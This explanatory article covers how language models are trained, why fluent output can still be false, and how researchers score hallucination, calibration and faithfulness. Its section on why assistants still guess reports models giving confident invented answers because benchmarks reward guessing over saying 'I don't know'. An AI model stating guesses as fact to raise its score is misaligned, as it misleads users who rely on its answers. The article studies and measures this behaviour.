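# Fluency and Factual Accuracy in Text Written by Language Models

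## What do fluency and factual accuracy mean in generated text?

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to follow a text is, whatever it claims. Factual accuracy is the degree to which its claims are true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, but they sometimes get facts wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists false information among the remaining weaknesses of current systems.

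### How a language model comes to write

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the process on the longer text. A two-page memo takes many hundreds of these rounds. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the output as plausible continuation rather than verified facts that the model has looked up.

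Developers build such a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. The developers run an immense amount of text through the network, much of it from the internet. At each point the network predicts the next word, and where the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. During pre-training, nobody marks sentences as true or false. The network is given only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains.

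A base model only continues text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it may well supply a date even if the birthday of Kalai, a computer scientist, never appeared in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that patterns such as grammar recur often enough for a network to learn them, while one-off facts such as birthdays do not.

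Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it further on examples of requests and good replies. Next, in preference training, people or other AI models compare answers, and the developers adjust the weights to favor the kind the raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Finally, they put the model inside a product with a chat window, content filters and often web search.

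Post-training also changes the style of the prose. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings to continue, then ran the continuations through AI-writing detectors. Pangram, the strongest detector in the test, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models. These results suggest that the familiar assistant style, with its smooth phrasing and regular structure, comes largely from post-training. They are little evidence of which text was better, because detectors respond to recognisable style.

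### One business sentence, five ways

Harrow Foods is an invented company whose audited accounts show revenue of £50 million in 2024 and £54 million in 2025, a rise of 8%. An assistant might report the increase in any of the following ways.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Fluent and true | Revenue rose 8% in 2025, to £54 million. |
| Fluent and false | Revenue rose 18% in 2025, to £54 million. |
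| Clumsy and true | In 2025 revenue it has rose of 8%, until £54 million. |
| Clumsy and false | In 2025 revenue it has rose of 18%, until £54 million. |
| Fluent, false, and faithful to a wrong source | Revenue rose 12% in 2025, to £54 million. (The assistant was summarising a trade magazine that had misprinted the figure.) |

The fluent true sentence and the fluent false one differ by a single digit, and nothing in the wording shows which is true. An editor who knows nothing about Harrow Foods could fix the clumsy true sentence in a few seconds, but to fix the fluent false one would need the company's accounts, or at least the previous year's revenue to calculate the correct figure.

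Each sentence also contains more than one claim, meaning a statement that a reader can check on its own. In "Revenue rose 18% in 2025, to £54 million", the total is right but the growth rate is wrong. Calling the whole sentence false is fine in conversation but too imprecise for measuring accuracy.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its given source says, whether or not the source is true. The sentence about a 12% rise is faithful because the assistant reported the magazine's figure exactly, but it is wrong because the magazine was wrong. If the assistant had written 8%, perhaps from another document, the summary would have been true but unfaithful. The difference matters in offices, where much of what people ask an assistant to do is condense documents they already have, because a faithful summary can repeat the original's mistakes.

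Polish and assertiveness are also easy to confuse with fluency. Polish is fluency together with tidy structure, formatting and a professional tone. Putting the 18% sentence under the heading "Key financial highlights", with the figure in bold, makes it more polished, but the figure is still wrong. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims. "Revenue appears to have risen by 18%" is as fluent as the original but less assertive.

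Hallucination is the usual word for a model's own false statements, though researchers do not quite agree on what it covers. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, require the content to be fluent and grammatical as well as inaccurate or unsupported by evidence. By that definition, the fluent 18% sentence is a hallucination and the clumsy one is not, though both contain the same error. Text that is correct but badly written is easier to classify. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, annotators mark a badly written answer as "no hallucination" as long as it contains the correct answer.

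Many researchers divide hallucinations by what they contradict. A factuality hallucination contradicts established facts, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from the prompt or the document supplied. Others use the terms "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work on birthdays, illustrates the intrinsic kind with a model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, a word in the user's question. These schemes overlap, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the field is still working out its categories. A workable definition of a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a language model. The misprinted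 12% is a factual error, but it fits this definition badly because the model had a source for the figure.

### Scoring fluency

The oldest method is to ask people to rate the text. For SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts and five paid crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Fluency means that individual sentences are well formed. Consistency, SummEval's name for something close to faithfulness, means that no statement contradicts the source article. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) later had AI models rate the same summaries. They gave the models the source article for every criterion except fluency, because SummEval defines fluency over the summary alone. Raters for *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, are likewise instructed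 to grade the flow of the language without considering the accuracy of the content.

A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns. The probability of a whole text is a product of one term per word:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

"Revenue it has rose" scores poorly because a model assigns a low probability to those words in that order. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) point out a known flaw in this method in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. Each additional word multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long sentence scores lower than a short one even when both are idiomatic. The formula also has no term for truth. A model with no knowledge of Harrow Foods is unlikely to assign "8%" a much higher probability than "18%".

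The newest method uses an AI judge, a language model that follows a written rubric, to rate fluency. Anand and colleagues instructed theirs to disregard false or implausible claims, adding that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." Their rubric also excludes polish, so plain or casual prose can earn full marks and neat headings earn nothing. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) told their judge to "IGNORE factual content or relevance". Their scale runs from 0 to 4, with a sample sentence for each score. "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" rates a 2. The sample for a 4 uses faultless academic English to report promising results from an invented experiment.

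Fluency scores from an AI judge need to be checked against expert readers before anyone relies on them. Haldar and colleagues compared two AI judges with SummEval's experts using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. On fluency, supposedly the easy criterion, Gemma 3 scored −0.42 and Qwen 3.5 scored −0.11, while on the other three criteria the judges scored between 0.48 and 0.64. SummEval's crowd workers scored −0.39 on fluency over the whole collection. The prompt may partly explain the AI judges' low fluency scores, because it told them to look for formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case.

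### Scoring factual accuracy

The standard procedure for measuring accuracy comes from *FActScore* (2023). The evaluator splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen source of knowledge. The score is the fraction of statements that the source supports. For example, "Revenue rose 18% in 2025, to £54 million" contains two atomic facts. If the company's accounts support only one of them, the sentence scores 50%.

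*OpenFActScore* (2025) states the assumptions behind that number: whether the source supports a statement is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every statement counts equally. The last assumption is the doubtful one for business use, since Harrow's board would probably care far more about the growth rate than a score of 50% implies. The measure also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

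Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The answers contained 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer. Three professional annotators judged each claim against web pages from a list of accountable sites. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or around $85 for an average answer.

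Despite the money spent, the annotators could not establish whether 29% of the claims were true or false from the pages they had. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false, though questions built around misleading information are likely to be harder than everyday ones. The team also had to set a reference date, because the right answer to 46% of the questions can change over time. They labelled each claim by its importance to the question as well. One model, asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, wrongly replied that it normally incurs a fee. If all claims had equal weight, that mistake would count no more than a slip in a passing remark.

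Automatic checkers cost much less than human annotators. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested several on 786 claims from machine-written biographies. SAFE, which runs five web searches per claim, took 28 minutes and $0.49 per response, and matched the annotators' majority verdict on 84% of claims. The study's own method, BAFE, searches once per claim and matched on 89%.

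Factual accuracy takes more work to score than fluency. A judge can score fluency by reading the text once, without consulting anything else. Factual accuracy depends on whether the text matches the world, so the judge must find evidence for or against each claim and decide whether that evidence is reliable. Faithfulness takes an intermediate amount of work, because the judge must read the source document but need not search beyond it.

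Machine translation researchers long used separate scales for fluency, or how well a translation respects the norms of the target language, and adequacy, or how much of the original's information it preserves. Adequacy is closer to faithfulness than to factual accuracy, because a good translation of a false sentence is also false. Lim and colleagues describe a common view among people who assess translations that fluency and adequacy are highly correlated and that annotators can hardly tell them apart. The field's main annual evaluation has recently used a single combined score.

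Such a correlation could arise because better systems produce text that is both smoother and more faithful, or because smooth wording leads raters to give higher marks for meaning. This raises two questions about text from language models. The first is whether fluency and factual accuracy vary independently, so that a well-written answer is no more likely to be true than a clumsy one. The second is whether readers can judge accuracy separately from fluency, since ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, may affect what they believe.

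## Why do language models learn to write well more easily than to state facts correctly?

A language model gets practice in grammar from every sentence of its training text, while a particular fact may appear in only one sentence, or in none. For example, thousands of company reports contain some version of "Revenue rose 8% in 2025", but the growth rate of Harrow Foods might appear only in its own accounts.

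*Probing Across Time* (2021) tested RoBERTa, an early model that learns by filling in missing words, at many points during its pre-training. RoBERTa picked up linguistic knowledge quickly, and factual and commonsense knowledge more slowly. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models of this type learn the rules of syntax within roughly the first 20% of pre-training. They can also learn syntax from very little text. A model with 8 million weights, trained on only 30 million words of child-directed speech, handled syntax about as well as standard models with over ten times as many weights and 1,000 times as much text. These models are small by today's standards, but the likely reason for the result still applies, which is that people talking to children use most of the grammar of English and mention hardly any of the facts in an encyclopedia.

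### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can learn a rule for comparing numbers from examples and use it to work out that 572 is less than 120,523, but there is no rule for working out who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday.

Their sandwich example also shows how good prediction can lead to false statements. A phone keyboard should suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" because people often type both. A model that uses the same probabilities to write sentences about people's lunches will mostly describe lunches that never happened.

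Kalai and colleagues compare the two tasks to learning from labeled pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced program would keep making mistakes on new photographs, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into an inequality, first in a September 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. They compare producing valid text with recognising it.

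A large set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts, V, and texts with at least one error, E. The training text is assumed to come only from V, which is generous, since real training text contains plenty of mistakes. In a test the researchers call Is-It-Valid, the task is to label each example "valid" or "error". Half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from E.

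Any language model can serve as the labeller. If the model assigns a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, the label is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". The theorem links the mistakes in this labelling to the mistakes in the model's own writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model labels wrongly.
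- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) is a mismatch between the model and its training source. Take all the texts that the model labels "valid". δ is the difference between the probability that the model generates one of them and the probability that the training source does.

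To prove this, suppose the model labels a false text "valid". That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

Suppose the model labels some true texts "error" because it gives each of them too little probability. True texts make up only half the test, so the mislabeled ones have twice as large a share of the training source as of the test. The total probability the model gives to all texts below the threshold matches their share of the training source to within δ. The true texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the model must give the rest to errors.

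The inequality would be weak if δ were usually large, but pre-training tends to make δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, correcting that total would improve its next-word predictions, and training adjusts the weights until no such easy improvement remains. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which is agreement between confidence and results. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

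### Birthdays and spelling in the formula

If a person never appears in the training text, a base model that has learned only that people have birthdays gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This ignores leap years and, for now, the answer "I don't know". One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is just below that, the model labels every date "error", including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0.

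err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.997.

Next, suppose 80% of birthday questions are about people whose dates the model has learned perfectly, and 20% are about people it has never encountered. The model now labels 10% of the test wrongly, so its minimum error rate is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or about 0.197, which is roughly one birthday in five.

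Developers can estimate what share of facts is missing from their training text, even though they cannot count them. Kalai and Vempala do this with a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a text has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday comes up only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. A further mention from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is not already in the text. Kalai and colleagues base their best-known figure on this reasoning. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

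The word "about" covers some correction terms, which shrink as the number of mentions grows. With 100 million mentions of birthdays and a δ of zero, the full formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million mentions, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the once-seen share, so no one could prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

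Spelling gives a very different result. One of the researchers' invalid examples is "Greatings. How kan eye help?" A model that has seen "Greetings" thousands of times gives the misspelled version very little probability and labels both correctly. If the model mislabels one example in 1,000, the minimum error rate set by the formula is at most 0.2%. If it mislabels none, the minimum is zero. A low minimum does not prove that models spell well, but it explains how the same training can produce a model that spells almost perfectly and states birthdays unreliably.

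Some models cannot capture even regular patterns. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. Modern networks use far more context, so they can learn grammar that trigram models could not.

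Poor models can also explain errors that have little to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than in letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references appear many times in the training text, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The share of facts seen only once in training therefore explains some hallucinations but not others, including some that matter a good deal in research documents.

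### Testing the link with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that predict each item from the one before. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is compatible with the theory, because the formula subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

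The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The researchers also tried making models overconfident, since the theory implies that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training the smallest T5 model, its hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But in the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition cut them by 8–10%.

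These experiments support the direction of the effect in conditions close to those the theory assumes, but they are much weaker evidence of its size in a large commercial model, which learns from messy text and goes through several more training stages. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied too much between models and datasets to be worth estimating. Kalai and Vempala, two of the theory's authors, reviewed the paper.

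### Going beyond the training text

A model that only repeated true sentences from its training text would never state a falsehood, but it would be little more than a search engine. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that any model that innovates risks stating falsehoods, assuming that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that the training data contains no clue about which unseen statements are true.

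Suppose there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. Any unseen statement then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A model will produce mostly falsehoods if it spreads its probability over many of these statements, and will almost certainly produce a falsehood if it puts all its probability on one. More training data does not solve the problem as long as the model keeps producing statements that are not in the data.

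The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that there are no clues, which is false for much of what people ask. A model that has learned to add can give the right answer to a sum that nobody has written down before. The theorem also defines truth unusually, counting a statement as a fact only if the training source could have produced it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it said something true that is not in Wikipedia. In their main experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that judges usually rejected new outputs. But the judges were deciding whether each text could pass as a review, which is closer to judging fluency than accuracy, so the experiment does not settle the matter either. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true may let developers reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

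Other theorists ask how much a generator must leave out to avoid errors. In a framework that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an algorithm sees example strings from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Its breadth is the fraction of the language that it eventually produces. Kalai and colleagues summarise earlier results in this area as a trade-off in which, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises will either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. An assistant could similarly give up breadth to avoid errors by sticking to a few safe statements on every topic.

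Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) found in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that errors and breadth, the share of the language covered, do not always trade off. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, they construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve exactly those levels. For that collection, accepting a worse level of either does not improve the other.

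These results concern uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to number one by one. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because there are only countably many programs. For every countable collection, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors and covers half of the language. The results for uncountable collections are therefore a poor basis for claiming that real assistants must keep making errors, although the theory sets no limit on how long an algorithm may take to stop making them.

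### Why the bound does not make errors inevitable

The Is-It-Valid inequality holds for any language model, including one that searches the web, but it sets a minimum error rate only when δ is small. Pre-training tends to make δ small, but later training may not keep it small. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything they don't cover. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it does not reproduce the mix of statements in ordinary text. Its δ is therefore large, and the inequality sets no minimum error rate for it.

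Abstaining, or saying "I don't know" instead of answering, is harder for a base model because it imitates its training text, and people rarely start a sentence about someone's birthday and then say they don't know the date. Adding examples of abstention to the training text does not remove the bound, since a calibrated model abstains at about the rate found in that text, whether or not it has seen the fact in question.

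Post-training can change this, because its aim is no longer to imitate text. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained version less so, as the theory predicts if post-training reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Web search also helps by supplying facts that the weights lack.

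The bound therefore doesn't give the error rate of any assistant now on sale, which has to be measured. The err term in the bound also counts whole texts rather than claims, so a ten-page report with one wrong date counts as a single error, and so does one full of invented claims.

### Why assistants still guess

If abstention is available, assistants could use it whenever they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that they often do not because most tests of AI models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

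p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when the result is above zero, which happens when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model raises its expected score even by guessing a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess loses almost 3 points on average, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

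Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has an AI judge rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

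Accuracy scores can mislead because they don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, as two OpenAI models from 2025 show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right.

Guessing can clearly raise a model's benchmark score, but it is harder to establish how much this influences the way companies build models. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, designs and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, but they do not measure how much hallucination results. GPT-5-mini is an example of a model that abstains often and was released despite the incentive to guess. Other parts of post-training matter too, including preference training, where raters may favour a confident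 answer.

Search does not remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing useful, a model under accuracy scoring still does better by guessing.

#### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points and "I don't know" might score 0. Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal differs from much of the earlier work on AI penalties in telling the model the penalty and in changing the main benchmarks rather than adding a separate test for hallucination.

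To see what difference this makes, the researchers added a simple check to four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know".

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without and with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.46, 0.55 |
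| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy. A developer who cared about rankings would therefore have had a reason to leave it out. When the penalty was stated, the check improved every score.

It also helped slightly when the instructions set no penalty for errors, though that comparison is less direct. Abstaining is pointless under such a rule, so each model instead chose the better of its two answers.

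Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Models can respond to a stated rule only as well as they can estimate their chances of being right. People also seldom give a scoring rule when they ask a question at work, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without one are closer to normal use.

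### Hallucination as a form of miscalibration

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as one of several failures in which a model's probabilities or confidence do not match what they should. A model that picks 7 far too often when asked for a random number, or writes the same few stories again and again, has the wrong distribution of outputs. An assistant that uses a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 has overestimated the problem's difficulty. In a hallucination, the model expresses more confidence in a claim than its past accuracy justifies.

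This need not contradict Kalai and Vempala's proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, because the two papers measure calibration differently. Kalai and Vempala compare a model's probabilities with the frequencies in its training source, while Hu and colleagues compare the confidence a reader sees with how often the claims are correct. The base model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated by the first measure, but when it prints "She was born on 10 September" with no sign of doubt, it is badly calibrated by the second.

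Good calibration, in either sense, does not guarantee true statements. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have no calibration error. If it were always right and still reported 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the largest possible.

Hu and colleagues present their scheme as a way to diagnose failures, not as a theory of their causes. They also answer the objection that these failures are separate problems with separate remedies, such as search for hallucination and more random sampling for repetitive stories. They reply that search supplies the missing fact but does not make the model better at judging what it would have got right without help. This is a fair point about the model, but a user who needs one correct figure may reasonably care more about the search result.

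They advise preserving the calibration that base models often have and post-training tends to weaken. This would give developers a usable signal. A system that accurately estimates that its date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right could run a search, ask a person or decline to answer. Calibration alone would not stop false statements, since a calibrated base model still produces them.

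## Does better-written output contain fewer factual errors?

Better-written output contains fewer factual errors in some comparisons and more in others. Across different models or subjects, writing quality and accuracy often rise together, because a stronger model or an easier subject tends to improve both. Among several versions of the same text, however, the most fluent may be the least accurate. Translation research shows both patterns in the same data.

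### Many sentences, or many versions of one

Suppose three sentences each have a literal, an intermediate and a free translation. A rater gives each of the nine translations a mark out of ten, first for accuracy and then for fluency. The marks are invented.

| Source sentence | Literal (accuracy, fluency) | Intermediate (accuracy, fluency) | Free (accuracy, fluency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 10, 8 | 9, 9 | 8, 10 |
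| A delivery notice | 7, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| A clause from a tax treaty | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

Within each row, accuracy falls by one point for each point that fluency rises, so the correlation is −1, the lowest possible. Across all nine translations the correlation is +0.8, because the greeting is easy to translate both fluently and accurately, and the tax clause is hard on both counts. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

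Lim and colleagues found the same reversal in real machine translations. Human ratings of accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39 over the whole collection, but among translations of the same source sentence the correlation was usually negative. For example, one German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" used "gab" (gave) and scored 25 out of 25 for fluency but 23 for accuracy, since giving a refund is not quite the same as issuing one. Another used "stellte ... aus" (issued) and scored 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency, because German normally keeps that tense for formal writing.

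Probability theory gives a reason to expect this trade-off. If x is the source sentence and y is a translation, Bayes' rule says:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

P(y) is the probability of the translation as German text, a rough measure of fluency. P(x | y) is the probability of the original given the translation, a rough measure of accuracy. For a given original, P(y | x) is proportional to the product of the two. A competent translator has already ruled out bad translations, which can score low on both measures, and chooses among candidates that all have a high P(y | x). The product is therefore about the same for each candidate, so if one factor is higher, the other has to be lower.

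When the researchers estimated these probabilities with a translation model, they again found negative correlations within most sentences and positive correlations, from 0.63 to 0.69, across whole collections. But the sentences with the strongest trade-off in the model's probabilities did not have the strongest trade-off in human ratings, so the formula explains the ratings only partially at best. In a collection of translations by language learners, the overall correlation between human ratings was close to zero. Well over half of those sentences had full marks on each scale, which left little variation to measure.

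These results are about faithfulness, but the statistical point applies more widely. Reports on well-documented subjects may be both smoother and more accurate than reports on obscure ones, but that doesn't show that the smoother of two drafts on the same subject is more accurate.

### Causes that affect both

Better design can improve both fluency and faithfulness to the source data. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) built a system that turns structured data, such as restaurant listings, into sentences. They adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write several candidate sentences, and trained a separate classifier to detect omissions, repetitions, invented content and wrong values. The system ranked candidates higher if the classifier labelled them accurate. Crowd workers rated its output as more fluent and more faithful to the data than that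 of earlier systems. On two of the four datasets, they also rated it as more fluent than the human-written references.

False input data can slightly lower both the fluency of a model's text and its faithfulness to that data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short data records about Czech and Slovak subjects to turn into sentences. Some records were true, and others contained randomly substituted names, places or dates. An AI judge, Kimi K3, scored the sentences from 1 to 5. The false records lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points and fluency by 0.071. When a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored the same sentences, the drops were 0.177 and 0.198, but its scores agreed less well with those of human annotators.

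This experiment also shows that a text can be true without being faithful to the record it is based on. One false record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

Fluency and faithfulness diverged much more clearly across languages. In Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with around 25,000 speakers, the two largest models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency. They mostly reported the data correctly in awkward Sorbian, so their poor fluency was a weak reason to doubt the content. The judge marked fluency more harshly than the human annotators did, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The smallest models averaged 1.43 for faithfulness in the same language.

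Better-written requests also tend to get better answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese requests for help with writing and produced English versions at different levels of proficiency. They ran 5,000 of these through 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with weaker organisation and vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. For the aspects of fluency in the main analysis, each extra point on a four-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. Because an AI judge scored overall quality on writing tasks, the study is good evidence that clumsy requests get worse answers but only weak evidence that those answers are less accurate.

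### Fluent text without support

Early research found serious errors in summaries that read well. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries against 500 BBC articles. For each of four systems, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but a system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

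The journalists' summaries had unsupported content in 77% of cases, about the same share as the systems' summaries. The journalists' summaries were the introductory sentences of BBC articles, and they often gave background that the rest of the article did not repeat. The researchers presumed that this background was true, whereas the systems' additions were usually false. BERTS2S, which started from a model pre-trained on general text, was the best of the four systems. Its summaries were the most faithful to the articles and the closest to the journalists' wording, but over 90% of its hallucinations were still false. Only 34.7% of its summaries were either faithful to the article or true.

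Maynez and colleagues tested whether standard quality scores track the faithfulness and factual accuracy of summaries. As an automatic measure of fluency, they used ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences in a summary with those in a human-written one. Its correlation was 0.16 with faithfulness and 0.11 with factual accuracy. Scores from a program trained to judge whether one text follows logically from another had higher correlations, 0.43 and 0.26.

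AI search engines attach sources to their sentences, which could help readers check them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four of these engines on 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. Human annotators rated the answers' fluency from 1 to 5, then checked the sentences against the cited pages. The answers averaged 4.48 for fluency, but the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

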